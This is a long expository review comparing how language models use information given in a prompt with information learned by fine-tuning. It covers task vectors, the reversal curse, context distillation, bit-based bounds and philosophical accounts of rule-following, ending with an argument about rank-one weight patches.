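Most of the tasks so far involve a familiar operation on a word or a short list. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tried to extract vectors for two tasks that require a model to analyse a sentence. One is to find the negation word, and the other is to find its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not" and the scope is "call customer service often". They used GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, with sentences from online reviews.

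With ten demonstrations, both models found the negation word in just over 60% of sentences. Their accuracy on scope depended heavily on the answer format. Qwen3-4B was right 76.0% of the time when asked to copy out the words, 69.8% when asked to bracket them, 32.6% when asked to name only the last word, and 0% when asked to mark each word with a 0 or a 1. All four formats require the same knowledge of scope, and a simple heuristic scored about 56% on each. If a model had a general rule for scope, its accuracy should not depend so much on the format.

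Yanaka and Yamamoto then tested the vectors on sentences that the models had got right with demonstrations. For finding the negation word, the best vectors restored about 90% of the correct answers in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. For identifying the negation's scope, accuracy was between 0% and 50%.

They suggest that a task with an answer of several words may be hard to put into a vector, or that the models don't grasp scope well from examples. The length of the answer can't be the whole explanation, because vectors also had little effect in GPT-J when the answer was a single word. Finding the negation word is simple here because it was always "not", "no" or "n't", so a vector that triggers a search for these words would be enough. To find the scope, a model has to work out the sentence's structure, and its weights may contain no procedure for this that a vector could trigger.

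### Following a rule without being able to state it

These studies look for the rule in a model's activations, but one can also ask the model to state it. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, made up 48 rules about items with seven or eight attributes, each rated low, medium or high. A rule might be that the first attribute must be low and the fourth must be medium or high. Other rules required only one of several conditions, or a minimum number of them. Four models with 24 to 72 billion weights received 100 or 200 labelled items, enough to rule out every alternative rule of the same kind. The models then classified new items and, separately, stated the rule.

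The models classified 67% to 83% of the new items correctly. The rules they stated would have classified only 50% to 63% correctly, and guessing would get 50%. No model named exactly the right attributes, and they typically listed about seven, which was nearly all of them. The stated rule gave the wrong answer for 32% to 39% of the items the model had classified correctly.

The models must therefore have classified the items in some way that their stated rules don't describe. They may have represented the rule in a form they couldn't put into words, or they may have had no rule and judged new items by their similarity to the labelled ones. The accuracy scores can't distinguish these possibilities. The models did considerably better when Liu and colleagues gave them the correct rule, so the explanation isn't a general difficulty with explicit rules.

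Liu and colleagues also gave the models parts of the rule along with the examples. Naming the relevant attributes helped when the rule required all its conditions to hold, and the models then stated the full rule correctly in 19% to 84% of cases. It did not help with the other types of rule. When the prompt also gave the permitted levels of those attributes, the models nearly always got the first type right. This is unsurprising, since they already had the correct way of combining the conditions and only had to repeat the information in the prompt.

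In a more informative test, Liu and colleagues added one wrong level to each condition. Although the examples contradicted it, the share of correct rules fell from 100% to 59% in Llama 3.1 70B and from 97% to 31% in Gemma 2 27B. The models often followed the stated information when it conflicted with the demonstrations.

Training can separate the ability to state a rule from the ability to apply it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to state rules from examples, and its success rate on new rules rose from 0% to 96%. Its accuracy in classifying items fell from 64% to 50%, no better than guessing, though it may just have stopped answering with labels. When the training included both tasks, the model stated 97% of the rules and classified 98% of the items correctly.

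## The same information in the prompt and in the weights

If reading a prompt amounts to training on it, a model should draw the same conclusions from information in its prompt as from the same information in its training data. Researchers can test this by putting examples or documents in the prompt of one copy of a model and fine-tuning another copy on them. A difference between the copies would show that the prompt's effect differs from the effect of ordinary training. It wouldn't contradict the theorem of Dherin and colleagues, because for any prompt and query, some change of weights reproduces the prompt's effect.

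### Rules and resemblance

Suppose a model learns that a red square and a red circle are each a "dax" and that a blue circle is a "wug", and then has to name a blue square. A model that uses rule-based generalisation calls it a wug, because a rule based only on colour fits all the examples. A model that uses exemplar-based generalisation goes by overall similarity and has no preference, because the blue square shares its shape with one dax and its colour with the wug.

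In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave small transformers a version of this test that used vectors instead of colours and shapes. One model saw the same labels throughout training and got no useful information from its context, so it had to store the labels in its weights. It always followed the rule. Another model trained on sequences with new labels each time, so it had to read them from the 12 examples in its prompt. It chose the two labels equally often, as it would if it relied only on similarity.

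Gradient descent can produce both results, so the contrast between them does not rule out gradient descent in context. In a simple linear model, four numbers describe each item, one each for red, blue, square and circle. Each number is 1 if the item has that property and 0 otherwise, and the label is +1 for dax and −1 for wug. One gradient step from zero gives weights proportional to (2, −1, 1, 0), so the blue square scores −1 + 1 = 0, which is a tie. If gradient descent continues until it fits the examples perfectly, the weights are (1, −1, 0, 0) and the blue square scores −1, which makes it a wug. The two transformers may therefore differ in how far the learning goes, though they are more complicated than this linear model.

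The type of generalisation also depends on earlier training. When Chan and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences that required the rule, it followed the rule in context too. In tests with colour and shape words, a language model with 70 billion weights was partly rule-based in context, while one with a billion weights generalised almost purely by similarity. Chan and colleagues didn't test how these language models would generalise from the same information in their weights, because that would have required retraining them.

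In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods directly using Llama 3 8B. Each input was a pair of whole numbers below 100, and the label was "Baz" or "Rud" depending on which side of a straight line the pair fell. The prompted and fine-tuned models got the same examples in the same order, up to 200 for each label. Their accuracy on new pairs was similar and improved at about the same rate.

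Their errors differed, however. The prompted model's boundary leaned towards the diagonal, as if the model were partly classifying by which of the two numbers was larger. Its line was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when the true line was at 60. The fine-tuned model's boundary leaned the same way, but less. When the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, the prompted model ignored the numbers and continued the alternation, so it gave every query the same label, even inputs that the prompt had just paired with the other label. Training on the pairs one at a time could hardly teach this, because a pair contains no information about its position in the sequence.

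The fine-tuned model's activations also formed two clusters by the middle layers, one for each label, while the prompted model's activations kept more information about the individual inputs. The biases appeared in Qwen and Gemma models as well, although accuracy varied considerably. Two models can therefore learn different things from the same examples and still score about the same on a task.

### Facts in reverse

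The best-known difference between the two routes concerns facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts had the name first and thirty had the description first, and the training data contained 30 wordings of each. The largest model then answered new questions as follows:

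| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on statements that put the name before the description, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data didn't help. But when the statement was in the prompt, GPT-3 models of nearly every size reversed it correctly every time.

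That comparison favours the prompt, because the prompted model had the relevant statement directly before the question, along with three worked examples of reversal, while the fine-tuned model had to retrieve one fact among dozens.

A reversed statement also has to follow from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that exchanging the two names often produces a statement that doesn't. If Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, it follows that Tom Cruise is her son. In a test of real pairs like this one, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but the parent's famous child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the results with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

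Berglund and colleagues suggest that the failure comes from the gradient. A training step that makes the description more likely after the name may add information about the description to the model's representation of the name, but it need not change the representation of the description. An outer-product update also works in only one direction. If the name is k = (1, 0) and the description is v = (0, 1), the update vkᵀ is the matrix (0, 0; 1, 0), which maps k to v but maps v to (0, 0). A prompt that contains the whole sentence produces keys and values for both the name and the description, so a later question can match either.

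One of their smaller experiments suggests that how a model learns information matters more than where the information ends up. In prompt tuning, the weights stay frozen and gradient descent adjusts a few vectors at the start of the prompt. Llama 7B, tuned this way on 30 wordings of a single fact, still couldn't reverse it. Although the information was in the context, it generalised like a fine-tuned fact. This is weak evidence because the experiment covered only one fact and one model.

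Changing the training can also reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, compared with 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved reversal by also training models on text with the word order reversed but names left intact. So the curse reflects how most language models learn from text, and weights can store facts in a form that can be recalled in either direction. Stating a fact in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model can reverse it, however. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) finds that small models with little pretraining also have trouble reversing a father–son relation stated in their context.

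### The same documents by both routes

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made the comparison fairer by putting an entire training set into the prompt. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored it by which of several possible answers it gave the highest probability.

The prompted model almost always answered reversals about the invented celebrities correctly, while the fine-tuned model almost always got them wrong. Guessing at random among the four names offered would have been right a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model did worse than that because it was biased toward any name it had learned to produce as an answer in training, whatever the description. A bias this strong could hide a weak memory of the right name.

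*Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) later removed this problem by also training Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce each of the names without any description. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still failed to reverse the facts, even with 16 attempts per question.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested syllogisms with nonsense words. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", for example, the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. After fine-tuning on 69 such pairs of premises, the model did somewhat better than chance, and with all of them in the prompt it did much better. Fine-tuning may have beaten chance because word associations happen to lead to the right conclusion in some forms of syllogism.

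Their most realistic test replaced the words in a network of 110 real categories with nonsense and spread the facts over 2,200 short articles. Putting the articles in the prompt worked moderately better than fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals, probably because the model could also use related facts to reach the answer. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles can use the fact that eagles have wings to connect eagles with birds. When the articles contained only one fact about a category, the prompt helped very little. The two methods didn't use exactly the same data, because the prompt held only an eighth of the articles, although many facts appeared in more than one article. With a smaller Gemini model, fine-tuning beat the prompt on some of the questions, including syllogisms.

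Procedures are harder to compare than facts, but Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment on one. They invented "derivatoids", which resemble derivatives in calculus but follow different rules: bˣ becomes xᵇ, "sin" becomes "meep", and a product u × v becomes v × u + du × dv, where du and dv are the derivatoids of u and v. They wanted a procedure the model didn't already know, because models can learn to map new symbols to a familiar process. For this they cite *Connecting the Dots* by Treutlein and colleagues (2024), which studies models that infer and describe structure scattered across their training data.

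With few examples, prompting worked better than fine-tuning. Adding examples hardly changed the prompted model's performance but steadily improved the fine-tuned model's. Both models handled combinations of rules that the examples didn't show about as well as familiar ones. For procedures, the two methods therefore seem to differ mostly in how many examples they need.

### Training on the prompt's conclusions

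A model that reasons better with information in its prompt can write training data for a model that has to work without that prompt. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini the whole training set as context, asked it to write out what followed from each document, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. The resulting model did about as well as the prompted one on the celebrity reversals and often did better on the other tests. The documents already implied everything in the inferences, but writing it out made it usable in training.

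This is close to context distillation, in which a developer trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with it. For a prompt C and a set of queries x, training tries to minimise

Σₓ KL( p(· | C, x) ‖ p_new(· | x) )

where p is the original model and p_new is the model in training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and it is zero when they are the same. If the capitals instruction gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.9 and the model without it gives 0.3, the divergence is about 1.15 bits, counting all other answers as one. The attention matching by Mishra and colleagues has the same aim, but it compares activations instead of answers.

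Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, prove a limit on how well any such replacement can work. Over a set of queries, the total divergence is at least

(bits about C that the prompted answers reveal) − (bits about C that the replacement stores)

A test of the limit on GPT-2 used a table of four facts, each with eight possible answers, or 12 bits in all. GPT-2's answers revealed only 5.14 of those bits. A replacement that stores 2 bits must therefore differ from the prompted model by at least 3.14 bits over the four questions. The replacements in this test were shortened tables in the prompt, and every one that stored less than 5.14 bits differed from the prompted model by at least the predicted amount.

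The limit matters much less for familiar tasks than for new facts. An instruction that picks out one of a thousand tasks the model already knows conveys only about 10 bits, while an invented dictionary can contain far more. Even a tiny LoRA module can store 10 bits, so if distillation of such an instruction fails, lack of storage is unlikely to be the reason.

A model may lose the ability to reason further from information when that information is distilled into its weights. Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two invented networks of facts, each spread over 7,140 documents, but added inferences for only one of them. On the other network, the model did no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. It had learned the added inferences without getting better at drawing others from what it had stored. Even on the network with added inferences, they suspect that the improvement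 in one type of reversal came from inferences that exactly matched the test questions.

### Stored statements as premises

So far, models have combined facts and reversed relations more freely when the information was in the prompt than when it was in the weights, so information in the prompt has worked more like a premise. But a model can also be trained on an explicit statement, and we can ask whether it then acts on that statement.

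Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on instructions of the form "Answer *question* with *answer*", using 1,100 invented question-answer pairs. For 1,000 of them, the training data also included the question followed by its answer. On the remaining 100, the models gave the prescribed answer more than 80% of the time, but less than 7% of the time when the instructions had the form "Answer with *answer* when you see *question*". Although the two forms mean the same thing, the instruction worked only when its word order matched the behaviour it described, so the models seem to have learned which words come after which.

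Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, ran a test whose results are harder to explain by word order. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on examples in which it refused to give medical advice about body parts but gave advice about broken objects. The examples left out some body parts and objects. For half of these, the training data contained statements that the assistant should give advice, and for the other half, statements that it should refuse. Each statement appeared in many wordings but never as a conversation.

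The statements shifted the model in the direction they described. The average change in log[p("Sure")/p("Sorry")], where "Sure" begins advice and "Sorry" begins a refusal, was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94). That multiplies the odds of "Sure" by about 1.8, so a probability of 1% would become a little under 2%, though Meinke and Evans give 3%. They found similar effects in tasks about weather and the sex of teachers in different countries, and further tests ruled out simple keyword matching.

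A stored statement can therefore influence behaviour much as a premise would, but in this experiment its effect was tiny compared with the effect of the examples. It also grew surprisingly little between models of 330 million and 175 billion weights. The shift was 0.42 instead of 0.58 when accurate statements about the body parts and objects in the examples were added, even though these should have given the model a reason to trust the other statements. Meinke and Evans couldn't tell whether the model reasons from the stored statement when it answers or draws the conclusion during training.

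We can see some of this directly when a model writes out its reasoning. Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on new facts, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train it to search its memory in writing. On syllogisms, the model did about as well as with the whole training set in its prompt. The improvement carried over to the second network of facts, which the reinforcement learning had not covered.

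Strict reversals, for which no chain of other facts leads to the answer, remained hard, but the model solved some of them by checking candidates one at a time. When asked for the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it listed fictional celebrities with the description it had learned for each. It rejected Cassidy Hammond, an architect, and Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer, and continued until a description matched. This let it use each fact in the direction it was trained on, from name to description, without reversing it. The method works only if the model generates the right name and recalls the description correctly, and the success rate on a single attempt was low.

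In such a run, the model takes facts from its weights and puts them into its context, where it can compare them with the question. Whether a fact can serve as a premise therefore depends less on where it is stored than on whether the model retrieves it in a form that later steps can use.

### Measuring both in bits

Chlon and Huang compare prompts and fine-tuning in a common unit, the number of bits that each saves in predicting new text. Predicting a token that has probability p costs −log₂ p bits. If a prompt raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.25 to 0.5, the cost falls from 2 bits to 1, and the prompt has saved one bit. They prove that, on average,

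saving = bits stored about the query + prior repair − decoding loss

The first term is the information about the right answer in the cache or the changed weights. Prior repair is the benefit of better general expectations, such as knowing that the answers will be names of cities. A context can provide this benefit even if it contains no information about the particular query, which is how Chlon and Huang explain why demonstrations with random labels help. Decoding loss is what is lost when the model fails to make the best use of the stored information.

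The equation holds for any model and any kind of memory that meets a mild condition on how it was built. Like the patch theorem, it therefore can't show that prompts and fine-tuning work in the same way. But it allows a fair comparison of how much each achieves. With GPT-2, which can read 1,024 tokens at a time, the costs in bits per token were:

| Task | Fine-tuning | With the text in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
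|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new Shakespeare after 4 passages | 1 pass | 6.98–7.23 | 6.59–6.68 |
| Predicting new Shakespeare after 256 passages | 1 pass | 6.80–7.13 | 5.68–5.70 |
| Recalling a text of 512 tokens | 1 pass | 0.62–1.92 | 5.44–6.64 |
| Recalling a text of 512 tokens | 4 passes | 0.62–1.92 | 2.91–4.46 |
| Recalling a text of 512 tokens | 16 passes | 0.62–1.92 | 0.23–0.36 |
| Recalling a text of 4,096 tokens | 16 passes | 5.16–5.52 | 0.30–0.39 |

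When GPT-2 had to recall a short text, having the text in the prompt once helped more than four passes of fine-tuning on it but less than sixteen. When it had to adapt to Shakespeare's style, a single pass of fine-tuning on four short passages helped more than having them in the prompt. If a prompt were equivalent to some fixed amount of this fine-tuning, the same amount should match it on both tasks, but here it did not. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, however, and a newer one would probably benefit more from four passages in the prompt.

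### Deleting a rule and contradicting it

An ordinary rule given in the prompt fails the third criterion, which requires the rule to survive the removal of its text. Chlon and Huang prove that the deleted text leaves no trace if the model recomputes everything after it.

If a developer only blocks attention to the deleted tokens, the keys and values of later tokens stay in the cache and may already encode some of the rule. The rule could then keep affecting the model's answers for a while after its text is deleted. Earlier answers can have a similar effect, since "Tokyo" and "Santiago" would remain in the context as demonstrations after the instruction is gone. Neither case makes the rule permanent, because a fresh run with none of this text starts from the original weights.

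On the fourth criterion, that later text can't cancel the rule merely by denying it, attention gives some reason to expect a difference. Chlon and Huang split the output of a softmax head into two parts:

output = α × (mixture of values from the context) + (1 − α) × (mixture of values from later text)

α = Z_context / (Z_context + Z_later)

Each Z is the sum of the exponentials of the scores for that part of the text. If Z is 9 for the context and 1 for the later text, α is 0.9. If another sentence adds 8 to the later text's Z, α falls to 0.5. Later text can therefore weaken a prompted rule in any head just by attracting attention, whatever its content. It can't dilute a change to the MLP's weights in this way, although text in the prompt can still alter the vectors that those weights receive.

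A prompt can nevertheless override a rule learned in training, and the training data affect how easily this happens. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small transformers on four kinds of task, including operations on bits and a Caesar cipher, with varying numbers of demonstrations in each training prompt. The rule for a given task was always the same during training, so a model could store it in the weights or read it from the demonstrations. At test time, the demonstrations followed either the correct rule or a consistent wrong one. For negation, the wrong demonstrations mapped 0 to 0 and 1 to 1.

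For operations on bits and strings, wrong demonstrations misled models more if they had trained with more demonstrations, and the accuracy of these models fell towards chance. On a task with two possible answers, a model that fully adopted the wrong rule would score zero, so a score near chance suggests that the two rules conflict and neither fully determines the answers. For arithmetic modulo 10, the number of demonstrations in training made no difference, and for the cipher it mattered only at the longest context.

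Uzunoglu and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Each fine-tuning example came with eight documents, and they varied how many were about the subject of the question. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer. They did worse with no documents, and worse still when the documents supported a wrong answer. Training puts less pressure on a model to store information in its weights if the context already supplies it. Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove that, for a given error rate, a longer context can reduce but never increase the minimum amount of information about a task that the weights must hold. The proof doesn't show that training reaches this minimum.

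So the fourth criterion doesn't separate trained rules from prompted ones as clearly as the third does. The prompt can override some trained rules too, and how easily it overrides the same rule can depend on what else was in the context when the model learned it. But in Confavreux and colleagues' experiment, the pull towards the diagonal persisted even with 200 correct demonstrations for each label, so a habit from pretraining can remain despite much contrary evidence.

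Wrong demonstrations and misleading documents also give the model a different rule or answer to follow, which a simple denial does not. None of these experiments includes a direct test, which would involve teaching the capitals task to one copy of a model with a prompt and to another with a LoRA module until both were equally accurate. Both copies would then read the same sentence saying that countries do not map to their capitals. If Uzunoglu and colleagues' results carry over, the outcome for the LoRA copy would depend partly on whether its training examples had come with demonstrations.

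## Whether a rule read from a prompt works as a rule or as a premise

Experiments can show how many queries a prompted rule is used for, which activations carry it and how long it lasts. Whether it works as a rule or as one more premise also depends on what it takes for a rule to guide any reasoner's inferences. Philosophers have given several answers to that question, many of which start from Lewis Carroll's dialogue, in which the Tortoise accepts each rule as another premise and never draws the conclusion.

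### Knowing a rule and applying it

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle replaced the Tortoise with a dull pupil who understands the premises and the conclusion of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil agrees and adds this to what he knows, but he still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is an ability to infer correctly rather than another piece of information, and that a person can have this ability without being able to state the rule.

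The philosopher Paul Boghossian holds that inference requires more than an ability, because one belief can cause another without any reasoning. Remembering that it's Tuesday might make someone think of an old teacher, but that isn't an inference. In his view, a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. Boghossian calls this requirement the Taking Condition, and Hlobil argues against it in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*.

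But taking the premises to support the conclusion looks a lot like accepting the line Achilles writes down as C. Calling it an appreciation of the connection instead of a premise doesn't help, because if a thinker has to appreciate every connection they rely on, they also have to appreciate the one between that appreciation and the conclusion.

Rule-following in general has the same problem. *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* examines an account on which people follow a rule if they intend to comply with it and act on that intention. But a rule is general, so they first have to infer what it requires in the case at hand. If every inference is a case of following a rule, this one needs a further intention, which needs a further inference, and so on. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian, also discusses this regress as a problem for treating inference as rule-following.

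One solution is to drop the extra representation. *Inference Without the Taking Condition* argues that people can infer a conclusion without representing that their premises support it. They may have to treat the premises as supporting the conclusion, but only in the trivial sense that they infer it. On a dispositional account, which goes further, a reasoner has a rule if it is built to move from premises of a certain kind to the matching conclusion. The account then has to explain how such a move differs from an association, such as being reminded of an old teacher. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who call the basic unit of inference a bare inferential transition. It has to work in the same way whatever the premises are about, operate on representations with a sentence-like structure, and follow a logical rule that leads from truths to truths, though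 nothing in the reasoner needs to state that rule.

Daniel Dennett's paper *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983) offers terms for the difference. Information is explicit in a system if the system contains a statement of it, and implicit if it follows logically from explicit information. Tacit information is know-how built into the way the system works. For example, a chess program may regularly bring its queen out early although no line of its code specifies this.

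By these definitions, the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" is explicit in the prompt. If a prompt contains only the pairs Japan–Tokyo, Chile–Santiago and France–Paris, the rule is neither explicit nor implicit, because the pairs fit "largest city" as well as "capital city" and so entail neither rule. If a model chooses capitals, something tacit in its weights must have contributed to the choice.

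Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, argued that our intuitions about what counts as "explicit" are inconsistent, and proposed a criterion based on whether a system can process the information in constant time. In a transformer, this criterion doesn't distinguish a stated rule from one that the model has to extract from a hundred demonstrations. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so both take the same number of sequential steps. If we count every multiplication instead, neither takes constant time, because attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones.

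A more familiar criterion is whether the subject can put the knowledge into words. *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit* (Kirsh, 2009) describes this as the prevailing criterion in psychology. By that criterion, there was at least some implicit knowledge in the models that sorted invented items better than they would have by following their own stated rules.

### Following a rule that one has just been told

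Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) is about people and the small neural networks of its day, but its account fits language models surprisingly well. Novices follow verbal rules one step at a time, using what Smolensky calls the conscious rule interpreter. He compares the rules to a program that runs on this interpreter. Experts and native speakers mostly rely on what he calls the intuitive processor, a network whose knowledge is in the strengths of its connections. He rejects the assumption, then traditional in cognitive science, that skilled people run the same kind of verbal rules unconsciously.

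Smolensky also describes how a network could follow a rule stated in words. The network stores the sentence "if this condition holds, do that" as a pattern of activity that its connections can restore. When the condition occurs, the part of the pattern that represents it reactivates the rest, and the network's ability to process language lets it carry out the action. The rule interpreter is therefore made from the same network as the intuitive processor. Each time the network uses the rule, ordinary learning also adjusts the connections that lead straight from input to output. Eventually these direct connections produce the answer before the network can retrieve the sentence.

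Smolensky calls the stored sentences S-knowledge and the trained connections P-knowledge (the letters suggest "serial" and "parallel"). A network can acquire S-knowledge quickly, by repeating the sentence a few times, but can apply only one such rule at a time. P-knowledge takes long practice to acquire, but its parts all work at once. It is also affected by whatever else the network has learned. For example, a child who used to say "went" may start to say "goed" after learning many regular verbs, because the old connections now compete with strong ones for "-ed".

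As Smolensky admitted, nobody could build the rule interpreter in 1988, because it required a network that understood language. Hadley (1990), in *Connectionism, Rule Following, and Symbolic Manipulation*, made this gap an objection, and he returned to it in a 1993 paper. Researchers who modelled the mind with networks assumed that rules had to be wired or trained into the networks, which takes time. Yet people can follow a rule of an unfamiliar form almost as soon as they hear it. Hadley concluded that people must form explicit internal representations of such rules very quickly and have general mechanisms for interpreting and following them. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gives an example with unfamiliar words. Anyone who hears "if glork then frum", and then "glork", can infer "frum".

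In-context learning answers part of this challenge, because a transformer with fixed weights can follow a rule it has just been given, at least if the rule is simple. When Liu and colleagues told language models the correct rule for sorting made-up items, the models did considerably better than with examples alone.

But this doesn't refute Hadley. He concluded that there must be a general mechanism for following rules, and he could say that pretraining has produced one. He opposed a network with a separate trained structure for every rule. A transformer's success with a new rule doesn't show whether it represents that rule explicitly, in a form that any other rule could take. Familiar tasks such as naming capitals are also weak evidence here, because Hadley's argument concerned rules with a *novel* structure.

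Language models differ from Smolensky's picture in two ways. First, he put both kinds of knowledge in the connections, but a language model holds a prompted rule in its activations. Second, using the rule doesn't change the weights, so practice doesn't turn it into a skill unless a developer distils the prompt into the weights.

### The prompt as a temporary change of weights

There are at least three ways to interpret what happens when a model follows the capitals instruction. In the weight interpretation, the instruction temporarily changes what the network computes, much as different weights would.

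The best argument for it starts from ordinary functions. Multiplication takes two numbers, but if we fix one of them at 2, we have a function of one number that doubles it. Whether the 2 is an input or part of the machinery depends on when we start watching. A transformer is a function F(C, x) of a context and a query. Once the model has read the context, its keys and values no longer change, and what remains is a function of the query alone:

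F_C(x) = F(C, x)

A developer can save those keys and values, reload them, and run any number of queries through F_C, just as one loads a file of weights. Both are fixed before the query is processed. In linear attention the resemblance is exact, because the demonstrations add up to a matrix that multiplies every query vector. Adding a task vector at some layer has the same effect as changing a bias.

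This reading accounts for how a prompt can change the model's behaviour across a range of queries. But it is too broad, because fixing any context in F gives a new function of the query, even when the context is a weather report rather than a rule.

### Fixed weights as an interpreter

On the premise reading, the weights are like a program that runs other programs. A Python interpreter behaves very differently with different scripts, but the scripts don't rewrite the interpreter. Similarly, the instruction is data, and the weights contain whatever is needed to read it and act on it.

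Hu and colleagues' construction shows that this is possible, because the same fixed module carries out whichever algorithm the prompt describes. Some evidence from language models also fits. Instruction vectors worked much better after post-training, which suggests that following instructions is a skill stored in the weights. Models also reversed facts more easily when the facts were in the prompt, as one would expect if the facts worked as premises.

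The theorem of Dherin and colleagues applies to a network with random weights, so the capitals instruction is equivalent to a change of weights in that network too. But the network won't name any capitals, because its weights can't make use of the instruction.

However, an interpreter normally keeps reading the script while running it. Smolensky makes a similar point about people, who need the pattern that represents a rule to stay stable while they interpret it. A task vector can make a model do a task without any instruction or demonstrations to read. This looks less like interpreting a script and more like running one that has already been compiled.

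A script isn't a premise in the ordinary sense either, because a premise states something that could be true or false, while a line of code tells the computer what to do. The interpreter takes the script as data, but the script is also the rule applied to the numbers the user types in. If prompts work like scripts, the instruction can be both an input to the weights and the rule applied to "Egypt". The premise reading would then correctly describe how the instruction relates to the weights, and the weight reading how it relates to "Egypt".

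### A passing state that selects a procedure

On the selection reading, the prompt puts the model into a state that determines which of its trained procedures runs. Similarly, a pocket calculator gives 0.5 for the sine of 30 in degree mode and about −0.99 in radian mode. Pressing the mode key selects between circuits the calculator already has, without rewiring it or giving it a premise about angles.

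This account best fits most of the work on task vectors. The vectors worked best on tasks that the model already did fairly well without demonstrations. When Hendel and colleagues inserted a vector for one task into a run with demonstrations of another, the models mostly did the vector's task. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a vector that could trigger the task appeared only just before an answer, so the model seems to set the switch again for each answer.

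New rules are harder to explain in this way. In the regression studies, every prompt had its own random list of 20 numbers, and no model could have a trained procedure for each list. If the model instead has one procedure, "multiply by these numbers", and the state supplies the numbers, then the prompt supplies the content of the rule as well as selecting the procedure, which is what the weight reading claims. The invented dictionary of 32 entries raises the same difficulty, because the model can get the values only from the prompt.

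The selection reading is therefore most convincing for familiar tasks and least convincing for new ones. Even a single model may use a prompt's rule in both ways. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews such experiments and concludes that language models use different kinds of mechanism in parallel, from memorised fragments to compact general procedures. A prompt about capitals might trigger a learned procedure in some attention heads while others continue to attend to the instruction.

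### Premises have patches too

One might argue from a theorem of Dherin and colleagues that an instruction in a prompt works as a rule rather than a premise. By the theorem, any context has the same effect on a query as a rank-one patch to the weights. If the instruction is therefore equivalent to a change in the weights, and the weights are what applies the premises, then the instruction would belong with the weights rather than with the premises.

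The second sentence of the syllogism "All men are mortal. Socrates is a man. Therefore, Socrates is mortal" shows the problem. Suppose the query is a question about Socrates and the following vectors reach the MLP. The numbers are invented, and W is the identity matrix.

| Context before the query | Vector that reaches the MLP |
|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) |
| "All men are mortal" | (1, 1) |
| "Socrates is a man" | (1, 2) |
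| Both sentences | (1, 6) |

The patch for "All men are mortal" is (0, 0; 1, 0), and the patch for "Socrates is a man" is (0, 0; 2, 0). They differ only in size. If having a patch made a sentence a rule, "Socrates is a man" would also be a rule, and so would any other factual statement in the prompt, such as a weather report. Having a patch therefore doesn't show that the capitals instruction is a rule rather than a premise.

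When the prompt contains both the rule and the fact, it isn't even clear how much of the patch comes from each. If we add the sentences one at a time, starting with the rule, the rule contributes 1 to the patch's second entry and the fact contributes 5. In Dherin and colleagues' other version, which removes text from the front and leaves the rest in place, the rule contributes 4 and the fact 2, even though the prompt and the output are the same.

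Together the two sentences add 6, while separately they add 1 and 2, so combining them adds an extra 3. This extra effect is the same whichever sentence we call the rule. Neither a rule nor its premise does anything without the other, so we can't tell which sentence is the rule by measuring how strongly each one affects the output.

None of these papers makes this argument, and a defender of the weight reading could reasonably reply that although every context has a patch, the patches may not all be alike. One patch for "All men are mortal" should serve many queries, because the rule also applies to Plato and Aristotle, while "Socrates is a man" should matter only for questions about Socrates.

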